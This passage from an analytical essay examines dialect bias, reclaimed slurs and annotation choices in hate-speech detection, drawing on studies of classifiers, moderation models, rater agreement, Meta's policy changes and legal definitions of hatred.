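Other datasets had similar problems. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a simple word-based detector on each of five Twitter datasets. They ran the detectors on samples drawn from 1.1 million tweets by users who write mostly in AAE and 14.5 million by users who write mostly in white-aligned English.

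| Training data | Label | AAE users' tweets flagged | White-aligned users' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem (labelled by activists) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

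Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the table compares flag rates, not errors. A flag rate depends on what people post as well as on the detector's mistakes:

flag rate = (share of offensive posts × recall) + (share of harmless posts × false positive rate)

Researchers who treat a gap in flag rates as bias have to assume that both groups post offensive material equally often. Sap and colleagues make this assumption and say that checking it would require a deep understanding of social norms around profane and toxic speech.

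The formula shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a detector has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% for both groups. To produce the 17.3% and 6.5% in the top row, about 22% of AAE users' tweets and 3% of the others would have to be offensive. Those rates are hard to believe if "offensive" means that the people in the conversation would take offence, but much easier to believe if it means that a tweet contains a word on a list.

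Davidson and colleagues checked how much of the gap came from particular words by comparing only tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final -a, which African Americans typically use innocuously. Most gaps shrank, and some reversed. The Davidson-trained detector labeled 57.8% of these tweets from AAE users as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of those from white-aligned users. But when the hate speech and offensive labels are combined, the Davidson-trained and Founta-trained detectors each flagged over 99% of the tweets in both groups.

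These detectors hardly distinguished between speakers. They flagged the word, which appears in 2.25% of AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of other users' tweets, so a rule that treats every use alike affects AAE users fifteen times as often. Other features of the dialect may also matter. Even among tweets containing this word, the detector trained on the Waseem and Hovy data marked 14.7% of AAE users' tweets as sexist, compared with 10.0% of white-aligned users'. The researchers did not determine which features caused this difference.

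The way researchers collect tweets contributes to the problem. AAE is over-represented in the Davidson dataset because some of the words used to search for tweets are common in the dialect. It therefore contains many AAE tweets with a listed word and comparatively few without one, which makes it hard for a detector to learn what harmless AAE looks like. For the result in the table's last row, Davidson and colleagues suggest that activists may share other raters' biases. But the activists labelled tweets from the same keyword-based collection as Waseem and Hovy, so the choice of tweets could also explain the gap.

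### Trying to remove the bias afterwards

Relabelling a large dataset is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to train a fairer detector on existing labels. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tried several on the Founta data, with the hateful and abusive labels merged into "toxic". One method trains the detector together with a simple model that receives only the estimated dialect. The simple model is meant to capture whatever dialect alone can predict, so that the detector learns from other features. The researchers discard the simple model after training. Another method keeps only the third of the training tweets that are hardest for a model, on the theory that easy examples teach the detector shortcuts.

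| Training method | False positive rate on AAE tweets | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Some AAE tweets relabelled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives on AAE, but it reduced flags on white authors' tweets by about as much as on Black authors', so the racial gap barely changed. Changing the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If raters had labelled a tweet toxic but a detector classified the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the label to harmless. This affected 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that raters had labelled toxic, or 12%. When three of the researchers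 checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with an average of 84% of them.

GPT-3's rewrites often removed more than dialect. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the n-word became "guy", and in another a swearword became "like". Both tweets got a new label. In a third example, the swearword survived the rewrite and the tweet kept its toxic label. The new label therefore depends partly on whether GPT-3 removed the offensive words. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice and recommend hiring AAE speakers or experts to label the data. Their test labels also came from the original raters, so a detector that correctly classified a harmless AAE tweet as non-toxic could be marked wrong.

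Machine-written dialect can mislead tests too. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to produce the kind people prefer. They used rules to convert 1,843 prompts and their candidate answers into African American Language, another name for AAE. The reward models' accuracy at picking the answer people preferred fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave the converted texts lower scores than the originals.

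The results were different for human-written text. On 2,365 pairs of AAE texts and human translations into mainstream English, nine models scored the AAE versions significantly higher, six preferred the mainstream versions, and two showed no significant preference. The human-written texts had no prompts, so the two tests weren't identical. But students who spoke AAE had rated texts converted with some of these rules at only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been penalising odd sentences more than the dialect.

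### Reclaimed slurs

Detectors have even fewer harmless examples to learn from when tweets contain slurs. The test set used by Zhou and colleagues had 553 tweets containing a slur, a reclaimed slur or a similar term for a minority group. The uncorrected detector's false positive rate on them was 85.7%. The rates for all the methods are consistent with only 14 of these tweets being labelled harmless, which would mean that raters labelled the other 539 toxic. A detector can score extremely well on such data by flagging every slur.

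False positives are not limited to single words. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, discuss "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that some LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. They ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through a popular toxicity-scoring service, which rated a significant number of the queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. This probably reflects missed hate as well as false positives, since a white nationalist can score low by expressing hatred politely.

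*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of reclaimed slurs. Its IYKYK corpus has 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) and the b-word. The researchers recruited 21 raters through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and six to nine people labelled the posts for each word. For one question, raters supposed that the post's author belonged to the targeted group and judged whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. They also judged whether the use was derogatory, and whether a moderation system should report the post, first if the author was a group member and then if not.

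Raters from the same community often disagreed about whether a slur was reclaimed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, the last of which is no better than chance. Some posts were hard to interpret without context. Raters also saw posts where the f-word meant cigarettes and one where the b-word meant a dog. One trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men.

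Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's identity attack score for each post with the share of raters who wanted it reported. For posts with the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when raters assumed the author was Black and 0.14 when they assumed the author was not. Perspective never scored a post with the n-word below 0.40. In effect, it scored these posts as if their authors were not Black. For the f-word, the two differences were almost equal, at 0.31 and 0.30. For the b-word, Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the answers raters gave when they assumed the author was female.

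The n-word result points to a limit that better training can't remove. Raters judged the same text differently depending on who they imagined had written it. A detector that receives only the text must give a single answer, so it will be wrong about one of the two imagined authors. Giving it the author's identity might help, but Chance and colleagues oppose having systems predict people's identities because that would support surveillance.

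### Language models on the same posts

Chance and Chang tested eight language models on the IYKYK posts to see whether the systems replacing Perspective do any better. Four were built for moderation: LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. The others were the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama. Chance and Chang counted a slur as reclaimed if a majority of raters said it was, and treated all other slurs as derogatory.

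Across all three words, Cohen's kappa between the models and the majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest on the b-word and lowest on the n-word, where nearly every model scored below zero and the highest score was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post as reclaimed would have been that accurate. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

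The kappas are weaker evidence than they look. The models agreed with the majority most on the word that raters agreed about most, and least on the n-word, where raters agreed no more than chance. If six raters split almost at random, their majority vote is close to random too, and even an excellent detector could not match it reliably. The n-word result therefore can't show that the models understand Black users' language less well. Treating every non-reclaimed slur as derogatory also adds noise, since some posts, such as those about cigarettes, are neither reclaimed nor derogatory.

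Evidence that depends less on the exact labels is more convincing. WildGuard flagged every post that the majority considered reclaimed, and nearly all the derogatory ones. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, although its written policy prohibits only content that demeans or dehumanises people. A system that flags practically everything isn't distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones, whichever labels are correct.

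The test of ShieldGemma shows that a model's score can improve without its judgment improving. ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy, and Chance and Chang counted any post above 0.5 as derogatory. After they added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study.

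But the added sentence lowered scores for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang call this drop uniform, which is a little imprecise because scores for reclaimed uses fell about twice as much. For the n-word, though, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.15 for reclaimed uses and 0.13 for derogatory ones, and for the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory uses (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02).

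Lowering every score can raise F1 even if the model gets no better at separating reclaimed from derogatory uses. Suppose four reclaimed posts score 0.9, 0.58, 0.55 and 0.3, three derogatory posts score 0.8, 0.56 and 0.4, and the model flags anything above 0.5. It correctly clears one of the four reclaimed posts and wrongly clears one of the three derogatory ones, for an F1 of 0.33. If every score falls by 0.1, it clears three reclaimed posts and two derogatory ones, and its F1 doubles to 0.67. The AUC doesn't change, because the posts are still ranked in the same order. Because most IYKYK posts are reclaimed uses, a model that never flagged anything would have an F1 of about 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's 0.64.

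The audit has other limits. All eight models are several generations old, and WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The raters had to assume that each author belonged to the targeted group, but only the prompt with added definitions told the models to do the same. The basic test therefore partly measures whether a model makes that assumption on its own. The added definitions helped GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3.1 and WildLlama worse, so a platform can't assume that explaining reclaimed language in its policy will solve the problem.

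### Why false positives and misses belong together

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a test that a detector can't pass by spotting words. It has 29 sets of short, purpose-written cases, each covering one kind of hateful or harmless text, and many harmless cases share their wording with hateful ones. For example, "queer" appears in the harmless phrase "we fought hard for queer rights" and as an insult in another case. A detector that flags every slur catches all of the attacks but also wrongly flags all of the reclaimed uses. The four detectors in the original study, two of them commercial, correctly labeled only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed uses as harmless. They handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data had plenty of it.

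Tests of reclaimed slurs barely exist outside English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten other languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents of the English cases.

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) used both test suites to compare five systems, including three moderation models from 2025. They measured false positives on harmless cases that resemble hate, such as reclaimed slurs (in English only), harmless swearing, and posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. They also measured misses on hateful statements with no slurs, swearwords or explicit insults. The table shows two of the eleven languages.

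| System | English: harmless flagged | English: hateful missed | Romanised Hindi: harmless flagged | Romanised Hindi: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 22.7% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 19.9% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

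Reporting only false positives would be misleading, because it would make four of the five systems appear to treat Hindi speakers better than English speakers. The keyword list flagged nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, while the test cases, like much informal Hindi online, use Latin letters. The three moderation models also flagged less in Hindi because they recognised less. An audit also needs to report more than misses, since PolyGuard missed almost nothing in English but flagged three in five harmless cases.

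False positives and misses don't always trade off. Of the eleven languages, PolyGuard flagged harmless cases most often in Arabic (69.0%), and its miss rate in Arabic (15.9%) was second only to its rate in Hindi. Someone who saw only the false positive rate could mistake this poor performance for caution that protects Arabic speakers.

AUC helps show whether a system's errors come from a badly chosen threshold or from an inability to tell hateful text from non-hateful text. PolyGuard had the best English AUC of the five systems, 0.87, so a higher threshold could remove many of its false positives, though it would also miss some more hateful text. The toxicity classifier's English AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, so no threshold would make it accurate. In romanised Hindi, all three moderation models had an AUC of 0.54, and the large Qwen3Guard did no better than the small one.

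The newer models do better in English than the keyword list or the classifier, but they still make mistakes on reclaimed slurs. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the English reclaimed-slur cases. All three newer models, like WildGuard, were built to screen requests to chatbots, so this test falls outside their intended use. The cases are also short and artificial, and they may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the models' scores. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since two of them founded a company that develops detectors of harmful behaviour and the third advises it. Their argument that systems should judge what a message does rather than which words it uses favours that kind of product, though they didn't test their company's product. The error rates above don't depend on that argument, and the team has published the code and the result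 for every case.

### How to audit a detector on a dialect

An audit should start with posts that people actually wrote. Machine-translated dialect can exaggerate or even reverse a difference, as the reward model results show, and written test cases like those in HateCheck give little evidence of how often an error happens in practice. Choosing posts with a word list would repeat the sampling problem of the Davidson dataset, so it is better to draw them at random from authors who have agreed to take part and have described their own dialect, with a matching sample from authors who use mainstream English. Software can help find likely AAE posts, but fluent speakers should confirm the dialect, because the software relies partly on the same words that detectors weight too heavily. No author should supply more than a few posts.

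Several fluent speakers should then label each post without seeing the detector's output, and with the surrounding conversation where possible. They should label posts with slurs twice, once assuming the author belongs to the targeted group and once assuming the author doesn't, as the IYKYK raters did. If the speakers agree no more often than chance, auditors can report that, but they can't treat the majority vote as a reliable standard for scoring the detector.

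The next step is to compare dialects on AUC and on false positive and miss rates at the threshold the platform uses. Small samples can produce gaps by chance. According to Sabadin and colleagues, if a detector's usual error rate is 10%, it takes about 200 cases per dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a dialect with a 20% error rate, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% error rate. With 20 errors in 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 15%.

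These numbers apply to each error rate separately, so the audit needs 200 harmless posts and 200 hateful ones in each dialect. Harmless posts are easy to find, but if 3% of posts are hateful, a random sample would need about 6,700 posts per dialect to include 200 hateful ones. IYKYK raters received $45 for labelling 100 posts. At that rate, three labels for each of 6,700 posts would cost about $9,000. Auditors can save money by sampling more heavily from posts that the detector, or several detectors, scored highly. They also need to label some low-scoring posts, which include the hateful posts the detector missed, and weight the results so that each kind of post counts in proportion to how common it is.

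The same labels can also test the base-rate assumption, because the weighted share of posts that fluent speakers consider hateful estimates the base rate for each dialect. If the two estimates are close, a gap in flag rates reflects a difference in the detector's errors. If they differ, flag rates alone can't show bias, and only the error rates are comparable. Those error rates still depend on the labels, so auditors should also have people who don't speak the dialect label a subset of the posts. If the detector looks fair by these outsiders' labels but unfair by fluent speakers' labels, it has probably learned the outsiders' misreadings.

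## Labelling by a written rule or by the rater's own reaction

If an auditor asks raters "Is this post hateful?", they have to guess whether to give a personal reaction or apply some standard. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that researchers should pick one and tell the raters which. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own reaction to a text, as they would in an opinion survey. In prescriptive labelling, they apply a written rule, whatever they think of the text or the rule.

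Many datasets don't fit clearly into either approach. When Röttger and colleagues compared 11 English datasets, they judged the surveys by Sap and by Kumar strongly descriptive, meaning that they asked for raters' own reactions, but couldn't place the 2017 Davidson dataset on either side. Its raters had a short definition to apply, but the definition depended partly on the apparent intent behind a tweet, which each rater had to judge. When those raters split two to one, nobody can tell whether they disagreed about racism or about the definition. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets and found that 17% came with no definition.

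### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

To show how much the choice matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 raters in Britain to three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters.

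| What raters worked from | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reaction | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The researchers had picked tweets that split the original raters two to one, so people probably agree more than this about ordinary posts. The comparison between groups is still fair, and the difference is very large. Raters given the short definition probably fell back on their own views. They agreed with each other no more than raters giving their own reactions did, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which tweets divided them.

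High agreement doesn't show that the raters applied the guidelines correctly, because 20 people who misread them in the same way will also agree. The experiment also tested only one set of guidelines, and a worse set might have produced less agreement.

An earlier German study also found that showing raters a short definition did not consistently increase their agreement. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 56 people 20 tweets about refugees. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone answered whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or about 0.66 where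 some uncertainty is tolerable.

People who saw the definition did want to ban more of the tweets, 32.6% compared with 17.6% for those who didn't see it. People without the definition called 40.3% of the tweets hate speech, so they would have left up more than half of the tweets they considered hateful. People with the definition almost always gave the same answer to both questions. Ross and colleagues think these participants partly adjusted their opinions to fit the definition. The participants may also have thought they were being asked whether Twitter's rule requires a ban, rather than whether a ban would be right. The study is too small to separate these explanations, but either one is a reason not to mix rules and opinions in the same survey.

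Turning a rule into a checklist can also change the labels. In a study by Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), *Judging facts, judging norms*, some raters read an invented rule for forum comments and judged whether each comment broke it. Others never saw the rule and only noted whether each comment had any of the three features it banned, and the researchers counted a comment with any of them as a violation. The two methods should logically give the same result, but the checklist produced more violation labels. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for comments and 15 to 20 points for similar rules about school meals and pets.

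Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Detectors trained on the checklist labels produced more false positives when tested against direct judgments of the rule. The rules were simple and the raters all came from one crowdsourcing site, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a real hate speech policy. Still, if a platform will use a detector to remove posts, its raters should judge whether each post breaks the rule before they say which part it breaks.

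### One post and three questions

Suppose someone posts, "Back from the in-laws. I can't stand Catholics." The post could be a tired joke about a family visit or real contempt for a religious group.

- **Is it offensive to you?** A rater who takes it as a joke can correctly answer no, and one who feels insulted can correctly answer yes.
- **Would it offend anyone?** Yes, because some Catholics would take offence. A rater who laughed at the post can still know this.
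- **Does it break Meta's hate speech rule of February 2024?** Yes. Meta banned expressions of hate towards religious groups at the time, and gave "I can't stand" as an example.

The rater who laughed should therefore answer no to the first question and yes to the other two. A detector that flags the post is wrong by the rater's own reaction but right by the other two standards. Sap and colleagues asked raters the first two questions in their 2019 dialect experiment.

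If two raters disagree about whether the post offends them, they may have different views, in which case neither needs correcting, or one may have misread it. The labels alone don't show which explanation is right. If they disagree about whether it would offend anyone, at least one has wrongly predicted how other people would react. The answer to this second question is yes if the post would offend only one reader.

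If raters disagree about Meta's rule, either somebody misapplied it or the rule is unclear. The researchers can then ask an expert to correct the label, or rewrite the guideline and try again, so Röttger and colleagues consider agreement a useful, though noisy, measure of quality in prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, a low kappa may only mean that the public is divided.

### What rules offer, and who writes them

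Platforms have good reasons to prefer rules. Users can read a rule before they post, but they can't know how raters will react. A rule also lets a platform treat similar posts alike and gives users whose posts are removed something specific to appeal against. Röttger and colleagues add that a published guideline lets outsiders see and challenge the belief behind the labels.

In *Subjective Isms?* (2024), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat object to descriptive labelling on moral grounds because it treats every rater's view as valid. That may suit a question about whether a film review is positive, but it is much harder to defend for racism. In the surveys by Sap and colleagues, people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, and a purely descriptive dataset would give their ratings the same weight as everyone else's. Cercas Curry and colleagues want researchers to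 separate hate from offence and to ground the definition of hate in theory.

This is a strong objection to using personal reactions to decide what racism is, but a weaker one to collecting them, since a researcher may want to know how many people fail to recognise a racist post. Somebody still has to choose the theory and write the definition. If a policy team decides that a slur is always a violation, 20 raters from the targeted group who follow that rule will label reclaimed uses as hateful. The raters' identities matter less under a detailed rule because the policy team has already made the judgment. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which belief to encode can shut out minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

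Even a detailed rule leaves hard cases open, as a dispute over a fake video showed in September. The video appeared to show a Scottish councillor welcoming refugees even if they commit rape, on the grounds that white people do so too. Meta's policy forbids accusing a group of sexual crimes because of its members' immigration status, but makes an exception for accusations against less than half of the group. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, three readings of the video compete:

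- Meta thought the video accused only some refugees, and left it up.
- Most of the Board thought it accused refugees as a whole, and ordered Meta to remove it.
- A minority of the Board thought it attacked the councillor's supposed views, not refugees.

These people had the full policy and plenty of time, and they disagreed about what the video meant. A longer policy might have helped a little, for example by explaining how to treat words that a user falsely attributes to someone else, but no policy can anticipate every such case. For a test set, the platform can use the Board's ruling as the gold label, as long as it records that the decision was split.

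### Labels expire when the rule changes

According to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), Meta rewrote its hate speech policy on 7 January 2025. Meta renamed the policy "hateful conduct" and narrowed it considerably. Fortune (2025) reported that users could now call gay people mentally ill on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The table compares the February 2024 rule with the current version, Meta's *Hateful conduct*.

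| Statement | February 2024 | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't stand" a religious group | Banned | No longer listed |
| Men are superior to women | Banned | No longer listed, but unsupported claims that one sex is inherently less intelligent remain banned |
| Gay people are mentally ill | Banned | Allowed |
| Women should not serve in the military | Banned | Allowed |
| People of some nationality are stupid | Banned | Banned |
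| Holocaust denial | Banned | Banned |

A gold label from 2024 can therefore be wrong today even if the rater applied the rule perfectly. Suppose raters used the old rule to label 1,000 posts and marked 50 as hateful, and 10 of those broke only clauses that Meta has since dropped. A detector that applies the new rule perfectly will flag the other 40. Against the old labels, its recall is 80% and its F1 is 0.89. A detector that still applies the old rule perfectly gets an F1 of 1 and ranks first, although 10 of its 50 flags are now false positives.

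After a rule change, the platform has to update the test labels as well as the detector. This takes much less work if the raters recorded which clause each post broke, because the platform can then start with the posts under the clauses that changed. If the new rule adds bans, it also has to recheck posts previously labelled harmless. Labels that record personal reactions don't need updating when a company changes its policy, but they do become outdated as attitudes and slang change.

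Even a careful rater can struggle with a rewritten rule, as the post about Catholics shows. Meta removed "I can't stand" from its list of violations, which suggests that the post is now allowed. But Meta still promises, in the introduction to the current policy, to remove "expressions of contempt or disgust", and the old policy classed "I can't stand" as an expression of contempt. Someone who reads only the current version could reasonably choose either label. Before collecting labels, the evaluator should ask the policy team what it meant and add the answer to the guideline.

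### A legal definition sets a different bar

Researchers sometimes turn to the law for a definition that doesn't depend on a company's preferences. The Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026) defines hatred as an "intense and extreme" emotion "clearly associated with vilification and detestation". Under the Act, a statement doesn't promote hatred solely because it "discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". The definition follows earlier Supreme Court rulings, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada's stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026), and the hate propaganda offences require proof that the person wilfully promoted hatred.

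This standard is much harder to meet than Meta's. Meta removes posts that call an ethnic group ugly or dishonest, without having to prove that the user meant to promote hatred. Most such insults would probably not be crimes in Canada, and neither would the post about Catholics. A test set labelled under Canadian criminal law would therefore count many correct applications of Meta's rule as false positives.

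Legal definitions also depend on facts that a rater may not have, such as intent, which a single post rarely proves. And the law can be as incomplete as a company's policy. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) turned a European Union decision on hate speech into instructions for raters, but the decision leaves the meaning of "inciting hatred" to the courts of each member state. The researchers used the German courts' definition, under which a statement must be both capable of stirring up hostility towards a group and intended to do so. Another country's case law might have led to different labels.

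German law also treats some targets differently from Meta's policy, which protects people of every national origin. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) analyses a post calling for violence against ethnic Germans. On its reading of the German offence of incitement, the post attacks a protected group but can't disturb the public peace in the required sense, because Germans are the majority in Germany. The offence has three required elements, so a post that meets only two isn't punishable under it. A detector trained to recognise violent language about a nationality would get this case wrong unless it also accounted for how the law treats majorities.

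### Which disagreements a better guideline can settle

Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, sorts disagreement among raters into four kinds that better design can reduce and one that it can't. The paper is about political images, but the same causes arise in hate speech labelling:

| Cause of disagreement | Example with hate speech | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping categories | Raters don't know where "offensive" ends and "hateful" begins | A clearer guideline |
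| Missing or poor material | The post replies to a message that raters can't see | Show the conversation |
| Task design | The form allows one answer about a slur whose author is unknown | Ask once for each kind of author |
| Unreliable raters | Someone skims the post and reacts to a single word | Training and checks, or less weight for that person's labels |
| Raters' identity and politics | Raters disagree about whether a claim about immigrants is racist | None, so keep the separate labels |

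A better guideline mostly helps when categories overlap. It can also help when raters are unreliable, because a clear rule gives researchers a correct answer to check their labels against. It can't supply missing conversational context. Sirotkina warns that the line between reducible and irreducible disagreement is blurred, and that many cases involve both.

Narrower questions may also increase agreement between raters. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters who sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. When raters judged only whether hateful tweets were violent, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.67 across languages, though it ranged from 0.45 to 0.79. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different measures and different sets of tweets.

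"Irreducible" is also slightly misleading for disagreements over identity and politics, because a guideline can remove them from the labels without settling them. In the British experiment, raters with detailed guidelines disagreed about 6% of the time, compared with 26% for raters giving their own reactions. Some of the difference must come from clearing up confusion about what counts as hate speech, but some probably comes from raters setting aside views they still hold, as the instructions asked them to do.

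Evaluators can ask raters who disagree to explain their labels, which often shows whether they disagree about what the rule means or about whether it is right. If one thinks "migrants" counts as a protected group and the other doesn't, a sentence in the guideline will settle it. If both agree that the rule allows a post but one thinks the rule is wrong, the gold label should follow the rule, and the complaint should go to the rule's writers.

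### What decision will the score inform?

A platform deciding whether to let a detector remove posts under its policy needs prescriptive labels based on the current policy. If the labels recorded raters' personal reactions instead, the detector would score worse for following rules that some raters dislike. A regulator looking for posts that may be illegal needs labels based on the law and assigned by people who know the case law.

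A newspaper that wants to know which comments drive readers away should ask its readers how they react, because it can't learn that from a rule. A researcher measuring how much abuse a group experiences online should likewise ask the group's members. In both cases, a detector that matches a company's policy perfectly could still give the wrong answer.

Some decisions need both kinds of label. A company rewriting its policy can have raters apply the draft to a sample of posts, and ask other people how they react to the same posts. If the draft allows posts that most members of a targeted group find hateful, or bans posts that hardly anyone minds, the company can reconsider the clauses responsible before it trains or tests a detection system. It should keep the two sets of labels separate, because their average would measure neither whether a post breaks the policy nor how people react to it.

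The makers of public benchmarks can't know every decision their scores will inform, but they can at least publish the exact question and full guideline given to raters, much as Balagopalan and colleagues recommend. A platform can then check how far the benchmark's rule differs from its own and relabel the posts where the difference matters.

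## Which people have a claim to decide

Somebody has to choose the raters, whether they apply a rule or give their own reaction. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe a spectrum from "democratic" labelling, where every rater counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, where only some people's answers count. They would leave medical questions to people with medical training, and a community's norms to all its members. Hate speech resembles both cases, because recognising a coded insult takes knowledge that many people lack, but a limit on speech applies to everyone.

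Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Whose Ground Truth?* that there is no single correct rater pool, and advise dataset builders to consider which communities a model will affect most. Builders who take a majority vote of whoever signs up are also choosing whose judgments count. Fleisig and colleagues object that people can't easily contest that choice when nobody has stated it.

### The general public

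Hate speech rules limit what everyone may say, which is a good reason to let everyone help decide them. A representative panel also protects evaluators from the suspicion that they picked raters who would give the answer they wanted.

But equal votes make most sense among people who are equally informed and equally affected, and Fleisig and colleagues point out that raters differ in both respects. Someone who has never come across a coded antisemitic phrase will probably label it harmless, and that label counts as much as one from a person who has heard the phrase all their life.

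Crowd workers also represent the public poorly. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 Pew report which found that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were disproportionately white and young. Denton and colleagues add that workers tend to guess what the client wants, so their labels may not reflect their own views. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), recruitment and task design favour Western outlooks before anyone has labelled a post. A random sample of the population would fix the recruitment problem but not the gaps in knowledge.

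The public can decide what should count as hateful without labelling posts. Fleisig and colleagues quote Edenberg and Wood's observation that people in free societies keep disagreeing about basic norms and still find fair terms of cooperation. Legislatures do this when they pass hate speech laws. So the public has a strong claim to decide the rule, but a much weaker claim to decide what a particular post means.

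### The platform's users

Users know a site's habits and have to live with its moderation. An insult that is used as a greeting on a gaming forum could be cruel on a forum for bereaved parents, and regular users are most likely to know the difference.

Users also take sides when they report comments. In an experiment in *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), supporters and opponents of vaccination saw comments aimed at their own side or the other side and flagged those they would report. They flagged 55.3% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4% of the abuse aimed at the other. Of the comments that were merely critical, they flagged 2.8% of those aimed at their own side and 0.4% of those aimed at the other.

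These differences are modest, and participants distinguished abuse from criticism far more sharply than they distinguished their own side from the other. But criticism is much more common than abuse on most sites. If users saw 20 critical comments about their side for every abusive one, about half of their reports would concern mere criticism.

A more serious difficulty is that some communities are themselves hateful. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two homophobic people who bond by trading anti-gay slurs. Both consent, and neither would report the other. A community's judgments also leave out anyone whom abuse has driven off the site.

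An evaluator can avoid the worst partisanship by asking a random sample of users about posts by strangers, and by using reports only to find posts that need labels. Random sampling can't correct for a community that is itself hateful, so users' judgments should count only within limits set by someone else.

### What the targeted group knows

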